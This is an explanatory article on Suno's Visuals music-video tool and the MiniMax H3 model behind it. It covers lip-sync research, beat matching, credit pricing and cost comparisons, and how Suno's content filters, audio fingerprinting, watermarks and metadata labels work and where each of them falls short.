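MiniMax allows up to three recordings as reference audio in each H3 request, each 2 to 15 seconds long and no more than 15 seconds combined. The request must also include at least one picture or video. If H3 Move has the same rule, Suno would have to generate a picture first for anyone who starts a clip from text alone.

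For a full 15-second clip, Suno could send either the finished song or the vocal track, but not both, because each would use the whole combined limit. The vocal track gives the model a clean voice for the mouth to match but leaves out the drums, while the finished song mixes everything together. Both would fit for a seven-second clip. For longer clips, Suno could send the vocals and describe the music's timing in the text, or it could have changed the limit in H3 Move.

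H3's structured description can also include instructions for using each recording. In one of MiniMax's examples, a man in a pink suit holds a black lamb in a field. The instructions are to continue the music from the original video, make the man's voice resemble a second recording, and have him speak two new lines. The description specifies the words, their language, and that his lips meet exactly when the voice stops. Suno could fill in the same fields with the lyrics of a passage, so that the singer closes her mouth during a guitar solo.

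MiniMax's launch post has an example closer to Visuals. The user supplies a picture of a character, a recording and a video with a particular camera movement, and asks for the character to sing with vocals that match the recording.

People who run H3 themselves have had mixed results with reference audio. In *How define audio ref to the Subject 1*, a discussion thread on the model's Hugging Face page, one user wrote that lip sync to a supplied recording worked perfectly. When users tried to make a borrowed voice speak new words, the result often began with gibberish or played the original recording, though one user blamed ComfyUI rather than H3. Visuals needs only the lip sync, since the song already exists. However, these are the impressions of a few people, and they concern speech rather than singing.

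The soundtrack that H3 generates with the picture is less detailed than Suno's songs, so Suno would do better to replace it with the original song. The song would have to line up exactly with the picture, because the mouth movements follow H3's timing.

### Two research systems

Researchers have built systems that do the same job and published their methods. *AutoMV* (Tang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns a whole song into a video using only existing models. The system first separates the voice from the instruments, transcribes the words with timestamps, corrects them against lyrics found online and divides the song into sections such as verse and chorus.

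A language model in the role of screenwriter then splits the song into segments of 3 to 15 seconds and writes a scene for each. Another, in the role of director, turns the scenes into prompts for pictures and video. A lip-sync model uses the vocal track to make the shots where the mouth matters most, such as the start of a chorus, and an ordinary video model makes the rest. Finally, AutoMV puts the original song back in.

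Tang and colleagues tested AutoMV on 30 commercially released songs, of which 13 were in Chinese, 13 in English and four in other or mixed languages. They compared its videos with the songs' official music videos and with videos from other automatic systems. Three music-industry professionals rated the videos from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria. Each video had only one rater, so the professionals' level of agreement is unknown.

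In *YingVideo-MV*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a video model specifically for singers. The user supplies a portrait, a text prompt and a song. A planning module divides the song into segments and chooses a camera path for each, and the video model then generates the performance. They trained the model on about 1,500 hours of footage showing one person at a time, followed by 400 hours of musical performances.

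### Mouths and sung words

Speech is easier to lip-sync than singing, partly because developers have worked on it for longer. *From Sound to Sight* (2025), a paper on generating music videos, describes matching lips to speech as one of the most technically developed uses of audio-to-video generation, and making video from music as much less explored. Even YingVideo-MV processes songs with Wav2Vec, a model developed for speech.

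Singing also stretches and compresses words. At 120 beats a minute, a vowel held for four beats lasts two seconds, or 48 frames of video. The mouth has to stay open without freezing or starting a new syllable. In a fast passage with four syllables to the beat, each syllable lasts an eighth of a second, or three frames. H3 compresses time by a factor of about four, so a mouth may have to open and close within one latent step. Mistakes are especially noticeable on p, b and m because the lips must close completely, sometimes for only two or three frames.

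Other sounds in the recording can also make lip-syncing harder. Kaiber's *Getting started with Lip Sync*, a help page for another AI video tool, advises users to choose clear speech without overlapping voices, extract the vocals and add the full audio back afterwards. Voices often overlap in a pop chorus, and some may sing different words. Extracting the vocals removes the drums but usually leaves the backing singers, so the model still has to follow the right voice.

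Kaiber also recommends a single face looking towards the camera at a moderate distance. The lip movements may be unclear if the face is too far away, and the expression may look distorted if it is too close. The same advice probably applies to Visuals, since a distant mouth takes up very little of H3's latent.

Non-human characters are another difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that their system struggles with characters whose bodies differ greatly from a human's, such as creatures with many limbs. Suno encourages unusual characters, and the looks in its guide include wooden puppets. A puppet whose jaw only moves up and down can't form the shapes of most vowels, so even a perfect result would look less precise than a human singer, though viewers may be more forgiving of a puppet.

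Language may matter too. MiniMax lists 11 languages that H3 supports reliably in dialogue, including English, Spanish and Korean but not Dutch or Hindi. The list may matter less for Visuals, which has to match an existing voice rather than generate one.

Both research teams measured lip sync with SyncNet, a neural network that compares mouth movements with sound. SyncNet produces a distance, which is lower when they match, and a confidence score, which is higher when one alignment of picture and sound fits clearly better than the others. The table also includes people's ratings of lip sync.

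| Test | Video | Confidence | Distance | Human rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Official music videos | 4.62 | 8.68 | 4.47 |
| Tang and colleagues | AutoMV | 4.53 | 9.79 | 2.50 |
| Tang and colleagues | OpenArt | 3.61 | 9.88 | 1.73 |
| Chen and colleagues | YingVideo-MV | 6.07 | 8.67 | 4.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | InfiniteTalk | 5.61 | 9.18 | 4.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | StableAvatar | 5.15 | 9.49 | 3.9 |

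AutoMV's confidence score nearly matches that of the official videos, but the professionals rated its lip sync far lower. The distance score reflects more of this gap. A good automatic score is weak evidence that viewers will accept a singing character, so a test of Visuals would need human judges.

The two tests aren't comparable because they used different footage, and at least one of Chen and colleagues' test sets, HDTF, consists of people talking. YingVideo-MV's confidence score is higher than that of the official music videos in the other test, but this can't mean that it moves a mouth more accurately than real singers do. Chen and colleagues also used the confidence score to choose which clips their model should learn to imitate, so the model was partly trained to score well on this measure. Without that stage of training it scored 5.88, still ahead of InfiniteTalk.

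The human ratings of YingVideo-MV came from 20 participants who watched 15 videos. YingVideo-MV led InfiniteTalk by only 0.1 points in lip sync, well within the spread of the ratings. It led by much more in camera movement, scoring 4.3 against 1.4 for InfiniteTalk, which has no camera control.

OpenArt's result is somewhat relevant to Suno because OpenArt used Hailuo, MiniMax's earlier line of video models. Its rating of 1.73 shows how weak lip sync in AI music videos could be shortly before H3. But the rating doesn't separate the effect of the video model from that of OpenArt's software, and MiniMax has since replaced Hailuo's design.

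### Beats, bars and cuts

Brody writes that clips follow the song's structure, but he mentions the beat only in connection with lyric videos. Following the structure could mean only that the picture changes when the chorus begins. Lettering is much easier to move on the beat than generated video, because once Suno has the beat times, ordinary animation software can place every word on the right frame without a generative model.

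The invented song from the table of sections runs at 120 beats a minute, and its first chorus begins 40 seconds in. If a user makes a 15-second clip starting at 32 seconds, the clip contains 30 beats of half a second each. At H3's 24 frames a second, each frame lasts about 42 milliseconds and each beat lasts exactly 12 frames. The first 16 beats belong to the verse and the last 14 to the chorus, which begins eight seconds into the clip, after 192 frames.

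In a video at 24 frames a second, each beat of a song at 120 beats a minute lasts 12 frames. Few viewers would notice a cut that comes one frame late, but a cut six frames late falls halfway between two beats. At other tempos the beats don't line up so neatly with the frames. At 128 beats a minute, a beat lasts 11.25 frames, so even the best possible cut can be up to half a frame, or 21 milliseconds, away from the beat.

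H3's structured description can specify when such a cut should happen. MiniMax's starship example asks for one at 00:04.500. For the invented song, Suno's software could write a verse scene, a cut at 00:08.000 and then a chorus scene. These times are written to a thousandth of a second, but MiniMax gives no figures for how closely H3 follows them, so a cut may not land on the exact frame requested.

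Text is much less practical for movement. A dancer may step on all 30 beats, and a description of every step would be long and hard for the model to follow, so the rhythm would have to come from the reference audio. If Suno sends only the vocals to improve lip sync, it removes the drums, and the clip could have accurate lip sync but a body that sways at the wrong speed.

YingVideo-MV cuts where new notes begin most sharply, usually on strong beats, and aims for segments that average about one bar. With the two-second bars of the invented song, a 15-second passage would have seven or eight shots. That pace suits an energetic dance track but would feel restless in a ballad. Visuals users can probably influence it in their prompts, since Suno's prompt guide covers cuts.

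Measuring how well a video follows the beat is harder than it sounds. Tang and colleagues calculated how much the picture moved at each moment, eight times a second, and compared this with a series of pulses placed on the beats:

Beat score = average over segments of max corr(P, F shifted by up to 0.75 seconds)

P is the series of pulses, F is the amount of movement, and corr measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Because of the shift, a constant delay does little to lower the score. At 120 beats a minute, a video in which every movement came a quarter of a second late, halfway between beats, could score about as well as one with perfect timing.

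Music2Video, an older program that continuously transforms images to the beat, got the highest score, 28.7 per cent. AutoMV got 26.7, the official videos 26.1 and OpenArt 24.1. Revid.ai, which makes slideshows from still images, got 17. The score can help identify a video that isn't matched to the music, but beyond a certain point a higher score isn't better. Professional directors often let a shot run across several bars or have a singer stand still while the drums play. The score agreed with experts' preferences about how well sound and picture matched only 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

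### Images that fit the lyrics

"Pick up on your lyrics" is the vaguest part of Brody's claim. It could mean that a song about the sea gets a video of waves, or that the scene fits the feeling of each line. Literal matching is easier to build but often gives a worse result. If a singer complains of being left out in the cold, an empty kitchen may suit the line better than a snowstorm.

Tang and colleagues give several reasons a system needs the whole song to interpret a line. Lyrics are often metaphorical, and the same chorus can mean something different after a new verse. A switch from "I" to "you" can change who should be on screen. Some songs also mix languages.

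Researchers tested the value of lyrics by removing both the text and its timings from AutoMV. In a separate round of ratings, the score for how well the video fitted the song's theme fell from 3.08 to 2.11, storytelling from 2.18 to 1.29, and the match between sound and picture from 2.10 to 1.14. Lip sync hardly changed, since the lip-sync model still had the vocal track. Because the researchers removed the text and timings together, the test doesn't show which helped more.

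A 15-second clip contains only a few lines of most songs. If Suno gives the model just those lines, the model won't have the context that would explain a metaphor. Sending the full lyrics would be easy, as they are usually much shorter than the descriptions in H3's training data. Suno could also have a language model interpret the song once and suggest a scene for every section, as AutoMV does, but Brody and Hans don't mention such a step.

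A user whose prompt asks for an astronaut in a desert presumably wants that even if the song is about a wedding. The lyrics can then affect only what the prompt leaves open, such as the astronaut's expression or an object in her hand. So the video may seem to follow the lyrics less closely when the prompt is longer.

### From a clip to a whole song

Unlike a clip of a few seconds, a whole video needs the same characters throughout, some development from verse to verse and enough variety that the third chorus isn't a copy of the first. AutoMV keeps a shared list of character descriptions and inserts the right one into each prompt. When Tang and colleagues removed the list, the rating for character consistency fell from 3.07 to 1.22, and the experts noticed mismatched faces, changes of clothes and characters who swapped places. The storytelling rating fell almost as much as it did when they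 removed the lyrics.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the joins between video segments. Their model works on overlapping stretches of the video and moves the boundaries at each step of noise removal, so that neighbouring stretches can influence each other before either is finished. This modestly raised the lip-sync confidence score, from 5.79 to 6.07, and slightly improved the likeness of faces. Half of the published sample clips last eight seconds or less, according to Tang and colleagues, so it is hard to judge from them how well the method would work for a three-minute song.

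AutoMV's full-length videos show that automatic planning still fell well short of official music videos. The professionals gave AutoMV's videos an overall score of 2.19, compared with 3.64 for the official videos, 1.58 for OpenArt and 1.06 for Revid.ai. An AI judge missed the gap between AutoMV and the official videos, giving both an average of 4.5.

Visuals leaves most of this planning to the user, who may do it better than AutoMV's language models. But the more clips a video has, the more likely it is that at least one will have an error. If, for example, four out of five attempts have acceptable lip sync, the chance that twelve clips all succeed at the first attempt is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7 per cent. Suno returns two versions of each clip, which raises the chance of getting at least one good version of all twelve to about 61 per cent, if failures are independent. They may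 not be, because a difficult line is likely to cause trouble in both versions.

### Tests of Visuals itself

Detailed hands-on tests of Visuals are hard to find less than three weeks after its release. Hans comes closest to a review, but he judges Suno's demonstrations and doesn't describe a clip of his own. He complains that other websites that turn songs into videos often produce something other than what the user wanted while the credits run out, then doubts whether Visuals users will get results similar to the demonstrations.

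The comparisons of H3 with Seedance and Kandinsky fill little of the gap, because neither tested singing or used Suno's version of the model.

Users can check the matching themselves with a passage that includes words with p, b or m, a long held note, a few beats without singing and the start of a chorus. Going through the clip frame by frame shows whether the lips close on those consonants and stay closed when the singing stops. To find out whether the song affects the rest of the picture, users can keep the prompt and starting image the same and choose a different passage. If the cuts and movements stay much the same over a quiet verse and a loud chorus, the prompt is influencing them more than the song is. Users would need to try each passage several times to rule out chance.

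## What a video costs

A three-minute video in Standard quality costs about $27 to $32 if the user keeps every clip, and more if some clips fail. Suno's *Start making music for free*, which predates Visuals, lists the Premier plan with 10,000 credits a month, enough for up to 2,000 songs. At Premier's price of $30 a month, a song costs as little as 1.5 cents, so one video costs as much as about 1,800 songs. This difference probably explains why Suno sells Visual credits separately.

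### Packs and plans

Suno sells Visual credits in four packs. Two days after the launch, Hans listed the pack prices and reported that a 10-second clip in Standard quality uses 300 credits. The other figures in the table follow from these.

| Pack | Price | 10-second clip | Three-minute video (5,400 credits) | Footage per pack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 credits | $14.99 | $1.80 | $32.38 | 1 min 23 s |
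| 5,500 credits | $29.99 | $1.64 | $29.44 | 3 min 3 s |
| 20,000 credits | $99.99 | $1.50 | $27.00 | 11 min 7 s |
| 40,000 credits | $199.99 | $1.50 | $27.00 | 22 min 13 s |

The largest pack offers no further discount. It actually costs one cent more than two packs of 20,000.

东方财富网 gives slightly lower amounts of footage, based on Suno's pricing page, with about 75 seconds for 2,500 credits (the smallest pack) and 11 minutes for 20,000. Suno would get these figures if it counted only whole 15-second clips at 450 credits each. The smallest pack would then cover five clips, with 250 credits left over, and 20,000 credits would cover 44 clips, or exactly 11 minutes. So the rate is probably 30 credits a second whatever the length of the clip.

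Fast quality costs less, but Hans doesn't give the rate. Neither he nor 东方财富网 gives a price for still images, lyric videos or edits to an existing clip. An edit that regenerates the whole clip could cost as much as a new clip.

Pro and Premier subscribers get a limited number of Visual credits to try the tool, and then have to buy packs. Hans says credits from packs don't expire. Suno's extra song credits don't expire either, but according to the older list of plans, users need an active subscription to buy or spend them. If the same rules apply to Visuals, someone on the free plan who wants to make one three-minute video would pay $10 for a month of Pro and $29.99 for a pack, or about $40 in total.

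Suno also introduced a third paid plan, Platinum. It costs $120 a month, or $100 a month with yearly billing, and includes 20,000 Visual credits, 15,000 song credits and 120 song downloads each month. Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026), a price guide checked against Suno's website on 21 November, lists the same monthly price and allowances.

Premier and a 20,000-credit pack cost $129.99, so Platinum saves about $10 a month for someone who makes 11 minutes of footage every month. It also includes 5,000 more song credits than Premier. Packs are safer for anyone who makes videos occasionally, because Platinum's Visual credits may not carry over to the next month. Hans doesn't say whether they do, but the credits included in Suno's older plans don't.

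### What failed clips add

Users pay for all the footage they generate, including what they throw away. If a user keeps a share p of the footage, a three-minute video takes 5,400 / p credits. In the table, the lower price uses the rate for the 20,000-credit pack, and the higher price uses the rate for the smallest pack.

| Share of footage kept | Credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,400 | $27–$32 |
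| Four fifths | 6,750 | $34–$40 |
| Half | 10,800 | $54–$65 |
| One third | 16,200 | $81–$97 |

Credits are sold in fixed-size packs, so the cost rises in steps. A pack of 5,500 credits covers a three-minute video with 100 left over, but replacing even a four-second clip takes 120. If one clip fails, replacing it therefore requires another pack, which brings the total to at least $44.98.

Suno returns two versions of each clip, so the cost also depends on whether it charges for them together or separately. Hans says the smallest pack makes about eight clips, which suggests that one charge covers both versions. But Suno counts each song separately in its song plans. If it counts versions of a clip the same way, two 10-second versions would cost 600 credits.

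Suppose half of all versions are good enough and failures are independent. A pair then has a 75 per cent chance of containing at least one good version, so each finished clip takes 1.33 requests on average. The three-minute video would take 7,200 credits ($36 to $43) if one charge covers both versions, or 14,400 credits ($72 to $86) if Suno charges for each. Subscribers can find out which applies by checking their balance before and after they make a first clip with the trial credits.

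Reusing footage also saves money, assuming Suno doesn't charge for rearranging clips on the timeline. The invented song from the earlier video plan has 64 seconds of chorus. Repeating the first chorus's 16 seconds of footage in the later choruses would save 1,440 credits, or about $7 to $9. This works best if no singer is visible in the footage.

### Whether new models made video affordable

H3's price and speed allow a rough check of Brody's claim that only enterprises could afford AI video before the latest models arrived.

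MiniMax's list price for H3 in August 2026 was $0.13 per second of 2K video, according to Atlas Cloud, which resells access to the model. For the unmodified model, Pika charges the same at 2K and $0.08 a second at 768 pixels. Visuals costs $0.15 to $0.18 a second, about twice Pika's lower price. If one charge covers two versions, however, Visuals costs $0.075 to $0.09 per second of generated footage, close to Pika's lower price.

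H3 was much cheaper than its best-known competitor, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Leiphone's *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*, published the day H3 launched in July, put H3's price at one third of Seedance 2.0's and described the two models as comparable in quality. At three times H3's 2K price, a three-minute video would cost about $70 before retries. That would be hard to sell to people who make songs for fun, so the comparison supports Brody.

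But MiniMax already had cheaper video models. Coinis, another reseller, lists the company's earlier Hailuo 2.3 at $0.17 for a six-second clip at 720p, or less than three cents a second. Three minutes would cost $5.10, about a third of the price of H3 at 768 pixels. Coinis may have lowered its price after newer models appeared, but MiniMax's prices haven't fallen with every new model.

The cheaper footage would be harder to turn into a music video. A three-minute song would need 30 clips, and OpenArt, a music-video service that used Hailuo models, got very low ratings for lip sync in Tang and colleagues' test.

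A company that runs its own model pays for the time its chips are in use, so a faster model costs less to run per video. vLLM's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*, a guide to running the H3 model, gives timings for eight B300s, which are NVIDIA chips for data centres. The original H3 takes about 112.5 seconds, or 900 chip-seconds, to make a 15-second clip between a given first and last frame. FastH3 takes 10.8 seconds, or 86 chip-seconds, to make a clip of the same length from text.

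The table shows what these times cost at two assumed rental rates, $5 and $10 per chip per hour. The rates are illustrative, and a reader with an actual quote can scale the results to match.

| Version | Chip-seconds per 15-second clip | Clip at $5 an hour | Clip at $10 an hour | Three minutes at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original H3 | 900 | $1.25 | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| FastH3 | 86 | $0.12 | $0.24 | $1.44 |

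Suno charges $2.25 to $2.70 for a 15-second clip. Making two versions with the original H3 would cost $2.50 at the lower rental rate, so Suno would make little profit and might lose money. With FastH3, two versions would cost 24 cents, or just under a dollar if Suno's chips were idle three quarters of the time.

The 10.8-second time is too low for Visuals because it comes from a four-step version of FastH3 that accepts only text, while Visuals also has to process a song and usually a picture. The FastH3 versions that accept a reference picture take eight steps. Turbo, another fast version, can start from a first and last frame, and according to vLLM it takes about 16.5 seconds on the same eight chips. At $5 an hour per chip, that is 18 cents of chip time.

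Reference videos cost far more to process. The original H3 took 784 seconds on four B300s to make a 15-second clip from two reference videos, which comes to $4.36 at $5 an hour per GPU. A picture and a short recording should add much less, since they contain far fewer tokens. But if Visuals changes an existing clip by giving it back to the model as a reference, an edit could cost Suno much more than a new clip.

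H3's price and speed aren't enough to work out what Visuals costs Suno. The price MiniMax charges outside customers reflects whatever profit or discount it has chosen, and the 2K rate includes a second pass that Visuals may not use. The chip times leave out filtering, storage, trial credits and any licence fee to MiniMax. They also come from tests of other versions of H3, and Suno's version may be faster or slower.

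Brody's explanation is still plausible for the kind of video that Visuals makes. A fast version of H3 would leave Suno plenty of money for its other costs, while the original would leave very little. But his remark about enterprises exaggerates, because ordinary users could already afford short clips before H3.

### The same video on other services

Hans concludes that Visuals is cheaper than the well-known AI video tools, whose users often have to buy extra credits even with an expensive subscription. This isn't true of every service. The table compares the cost of three minutes of footage, assuming no clips fail.

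| Service | Clip length | Cost | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visuals, Standard | 15 s | $27–$32 | Clips matched to a song, lip sync, ready-made characters, timeline editor |
| Pika, H3 at 768 pixels | 15 s | $14.40 | Clips with generated sound |
| Pika, H3 at 2K | 15 s | $23.40 | Sharper clips with generated sound |
| Adobe, Firefly Standard | 5 s | $19.98 | 40 clips over two months, video editor |

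Pika is the closest comparison because it sells the model that Suno started from. Its prices are for making video from text, so clips that follow a recording may cost more. A Pika customer would also have to prepare the song, write a prompt for each passage, put the original music back and join the clips. Suno's higher price covers some of this work, as well as changes to the model that may or may not improve the result.

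Adobe sells Firefly, a general service for making images, video and audio. The Standard plan costs $9.99 a month and includes enough credits for 20 five-second clips. A three-minute video needs 36 clips, so the user would have to pay for two months or choose a larger plan. The video would also have 35 joins between clips, compared with 11 if it were made from 15-second clips.

Google charges by the clip in its video tool, Flow. With the Veo 3.1 Lite model, most users pay 10 credits for a 720p clip, whether it lasts four, six or eight seconds. A three-minute video would take 230 credits in eight-second clips but 450 in four-second ones, so a fast-cut video can cost almost twice as much as a slow one unless the user cuts up longer clips. If Suno does charge by the second, the number of cuts should make little difference to the cost in Visuals.

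Some services plan the whole video. SoundBoost's *Your song, directed* advertises a service that turns an uploaded song into a full-length video with cuts on the beat, lip sync and the user's own face. A free storyboard preview lets users reject a bad plan before the service generates any footage. With Visuals, users may not find out that a scene doesn't work until they have paid for it.

The price of a video from Kaiber, whose tool also has lip sync, depends on the video model, the clip's length and the user's plan. Kaiber's *How Superstudio Credits Work* lists 1,400 credits a month for the Creator plan and 7,500 for Pro, and subscribers use fewer credits for each generation. Users without a monthly plan can buy credit packs. Unused subscription credits never expire, so someone who releases a song every few months can save them for the next video.

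## Filters, checks and watermarks

Suno checks each request for Visuals before the model makes a clip, then checks the clip before the user sees it. Brody describes these safeguards as additions to the ones Suno already had for songs. *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) had set out the company's principles in August, including that AI should help people make something original rather than imitate existing work. This principle is harder to enforce for video, which can also imitate faces and characters.

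Suppose a user writes a teasing birthday song for a friend. They sing it into a phone, and Suno turns the recording into a finished track. The user then uploads a photo of the friend and asks for a video of her singing the song on a rooftop.

### Confirming the rights

The first time someone uploads an image or video to Visuals, Suno reminds them that the tool is for original creation and asks them to confirm that they have the rights to the file. Brody doesn't mention a reminder for later uploads.

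This may stop an honest user who hadn't thought about who took the photo, but it can't detect a false answer. An honest user can also answer wrongly, because the rights to a photo don't include permission to use the face in it. The photographer usually owns the copyright, but the friend in the photo may object to a video of her singing words she never sang. Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) prohibit using a real person's voice or likeness without permission, so the user needs her consent too.

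OpenAI was more explicit about this in its video generator Sora. According to OpenAI, users who uploaded pictures of people had to state that those people had consented, but software can't verify that either.

### Names, faces and characters

Suno then runs filters on the prompt and the picture. Brody says they are meant to block attempts to show specific artists, public figures, copyrighted works and other intellectual property. Suno hasn't disclosed how the filters work.

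A text filter can compare a prompt with a list of names or use a language model to judge what the user wants. An image filter commonly converts a face into a list of numbers that is similar across photos of the same person. It compares these numbers with those for the people on its list and reports a match if the two sets are close enough.

The friend's photo should pass because her face isn't on any list of celebrities, and the filter can't check whether she agreed to the video. A little-known illustrator's character should also pass, even if the illustrator never gave permission. These filters therefore mostly protect famous people and characters.

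The rules for naming artists differ between songs and videos. When a song prompt names a musician, Suno replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics, according to Shulman. In Visuals, users may name a film director as a style reference but may not fully copy the director's work, 东方财富网 reports. Distinguishing style from copying requires judgement, so similar prompts could get different results.

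Some requests may go through a second set of filters, but only if Suno uses MiniMax's servers, for example to preprocess prompts. MiniMax moderates the text, images and videos that users submit to its own service, as well as the expanded prompts. It acknowledges that its filters sometimes block acceptable content and miss content they should block.

### When filters block lawful requests

Brody warns that prompts may fail on Suno even if they work on other video platforms, and says this is deliberate. Suno hasn't published how often its filters block lawful requests.

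Users of Veo, Google's video generator, have complained about such mistakes. In *Veo3.1*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Piyush_Vaish reported getting an error message about celebrities after uploading a picture of a model who was not a celebrity. In another thread, *FEEDBACK*, an artist said they could not animate their own AI-made figure because Veo treated it as a real person. Two complaints don't show how common the problem is, and Suno's filters may behave differently.

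A simple calculation shows why a face filter can make many mistakes even if each comparison is very accurate. Suppose it compares every uploaded face with 50,000 celebrities, and the chance of a false match is one in a million each time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger's face matches at least one celebrity is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 4.9%

Suno could require a closer match, but the filter would then miss more photos of real celebrities.

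Most users probably make lawful requests, so even an accurate filter can block more lawful requests than bad ones. If 100 out of 10,000 requests break the rules, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest would stop 95 bad requests and 198 lawful ones. About two thirds of the blocked requests would be lawful, even though 98 per cent of lawful requests would get through.

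### Matching the song

Suno works with three companies to screen for existing music. Audible Magic and ACRCloud recognise recordings, and Musixmatch has a large database of lyrics. Suno was already using all three before Visuals. AI Musicpreneur, a blog about AI music, reported in June 2026 that Brody had named the three companies in a post about copyright safeguards.

Audible Magic says its technology blocks copyrighted recordings when users try to upload them to Suno. In the birthday example, this check would happen when the user uploads the phone recording, before they open Visuals.

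Recognition software of this kind uses audio fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of how recordings sound. Audible Magic and ACRCloud keep the details of their systems private, but one well-known method, used by the song-recognition app Shazam, works like this:

1. The software divides the recording into short slices and measures the strength of each frequency.
2. It keeps only the strongest peaks, which tend to survive background noise and compression.
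3. It pairs peaks that are close together and stores each pair as two frequencies and the time between them.
4. It looks for the same pairs in a database of known recordings.

A few pairs will match by chance, but those matches fall at scattered points in many songs. In a true match, many pairs line up with the same time difference. If 60 pairs from an upload all occur exactly 41 seconds later in one released song, the upload almost certainly contains part of that recording.

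A basic fingerprint can fail when someone changes a song's speed, as many people do on social media. Audible Magic sells a system called Broad Spectrum to recognise altered recordings, but Suno hasn't said whether it uses that system.

No fingerprint system can recognise a recording that isn't in its database, such as a local band's unreleased demo. A new performance of a famous song is also hard to recognise because the singer, instruments and timing all differ from the original. Comparing lyrics helps, since a cover usually keeps the words, but this doesn't work for instrumentals, and a short match may be only a phrase that appears in hundreds of love songs.

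The birthday song should pass if the user wrote its words and tune. These checks don't protect the friend, because they compare only sound and lyrics.

### Checking the finished clip

After the model makes the clip, Suno applies the same filters again, along with tools from other companies. It also checks for violations of its guidelines, which prohibit sexually explicit material, graphic violence and bullying, among other things.

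This second check is useful because a video contains much that the user never asked for. A harmless prompt for a space villain could produce a character from a famous film. A text filter can't detect that in advance, but an image filter may recognise the character in the video. Film studios are already suing MiniMax over characters generated by its earlier video service.

However, the check can't reliably detect what a clip means to the people involved. The friend may find the birthday video funny, but a video made to humiliate a classmate might have the same rooftop, the same kind of face and equally mild words. This is a realistic concern because Suno allows users as young as 13.

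Brody doesn't say whether users pay for a clip that fails this check. This matters more than it does for a blocked prompt, because Suno has already used computing time on the video.

### What a watermark adds

Suno says it will embed a watermark in each clip or image before the user can share it outside the platform. A watermark helps people find out where a video came from but, unlike a filter, doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

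Suno announced watermarks for songs on 6 August 2026. Shulman wrote that the company would adopt audio watermarking and fingerprinting "in the coming weeks" to work with distribution platforms against fraud and misuse. He wrote that the marks should resist tampering without changing what listeners hear. Suno also planned download limits that would make it harder to release songs in bulk.

The watermark seems to be aimed mainly at streaming fraud, according to Gil (2026) in *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs*. People upload large numbers of AI songs and collect royalties by having bots play them. Gil cites a North Carolina man who pleaded guilty after collecting more than $8 million with hundreds of thousands of AI songs and billions of fake streams.

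A simple watermark makes tiny changes to a picture in a secret pattern. For each pixel i:

marked_i = original_i + a × p_i

Here p is either +1 or −1, and a is the strength of the mark. To detect the mark, software subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by that pixel's p, and averages the products. This final average is close to a if the mark is present and close to zero if it isn't.

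Suppose a is one brightness level out of 255, which is very hard to see. A 1344 by 768 frame has about a million pixels. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels and the pixels are independent, chance will shift the average by only about 0.05. A score of 1 is about 20 times that, so the mark is easy to detect.

Compression makes a watermark harder to detect because it discards faint detail, which is what a watermark consists of. If only a tenth of the pattern survives, the score falls to about twice the usual chance variation. Roughly one in 44 unmarked frames would score at least that high, too many for a reliable detector. Combining the scores of the roughly 360 frames in a 15-second clip can help, but it helps less if neighbouring frames are similar.

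Developers of modern systems often train one neural network to add the watermark and another to read it. During training, they compress, crop and recolour the marked files so that the networks learn to cope with these changes. A stronger watermark survives such changes better but is more likely to be visible or audible.

Independent tests suggest that watermarks survive some changes much better than others. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 types of distortion, and none survived them all. The study covers sound rather than video and includes deliberate attempts at removal, so it doesn't show how often ordinary compression would erase Suno's mark. Suno hasn't published survival rates for its watermarks.

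Suno hasn't disclosed the watermarking method used in Visuals either, or whether the mark is in the picture, the sound or both. If the song already has an audio watermark, the finished video may contain that mark too.

Brody also doesn't mention a public tool for reading the watermark. Suno can presumably read it, and may let distribution platforms read it too, since Shulman wants to work with them on songs. OpenAI has previewed a public tool that checks whether an image came from its products. Without a similar tool, the friend in the birthday video couldn't use the watermark to find out where a copy came from.

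### Labels in metadata

AI companies can also record a file's origin in its metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound. The main standard, C2PA (also known as Content Credentials), uses a digital signature so that software can tell if someone has altered the record. Camera makers and news organisations are adopting it too. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) covers ordinary media as well as AI-generated files.

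| Method | Where the information is | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | In a separate database | That the file matches a known one | Unknown files have no match |
| Watermark | Within the picture or sound | That a particular tool made the file | Heavy changes can weaken it |
| Metadata | Beside the picture or sound | Which tool made the file, and sometimes later edits | Platforms often remove it |

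Metadata can hold more detail than most watermarks, and many programs can read it, but it is easily lost. Most social media platforms removed metadata from uploaded images, according to an earlier OpenAI help page quoted in The Verge Today's *Google synthid c2pa content credentials ai labelling efforts*. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

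A missing label therefore doesn't show that a video is genuine. OpenAI notes that neither metadata nor watermarks guarantee that content is accurate or legally owned.

Suno mentions Content Credentials when describing new transparency tools for songs, and says many platforms use these credentials to comply with disclosure laws. Brody mentions only embedded watermarks for Visuals, so it is unclear whether the videos also include Content Credentials metadata.

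### Reports and penalties

People can report clips, comments and profiles with a button on the platform, according to Suno's *Safety Center*. Copyright owners can also ask Suno to remove material. The company's Trust and Safety team investigates and can remove content, restrict an account or close it. A first offence may bring only a warning. Shulman says Suno may refer serious cases to the authorities. Users can appeal if they think Suno has made a mistake.

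User reports can deal with problems that filters can't detect. The friend knows whether she agreed to the birthday video, and she can explain why it upsets her. But she can't report the video until she finds it, and by then other people may have seen it.

The reporting button is also less useful once the video has left Suno. If someone posts it on TikTok, Suno can close the creator's Suno account but can't delete TikTok's copy, so the friend would have to complain to TikTok as well.

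### Labelling rules in the EU and on social media

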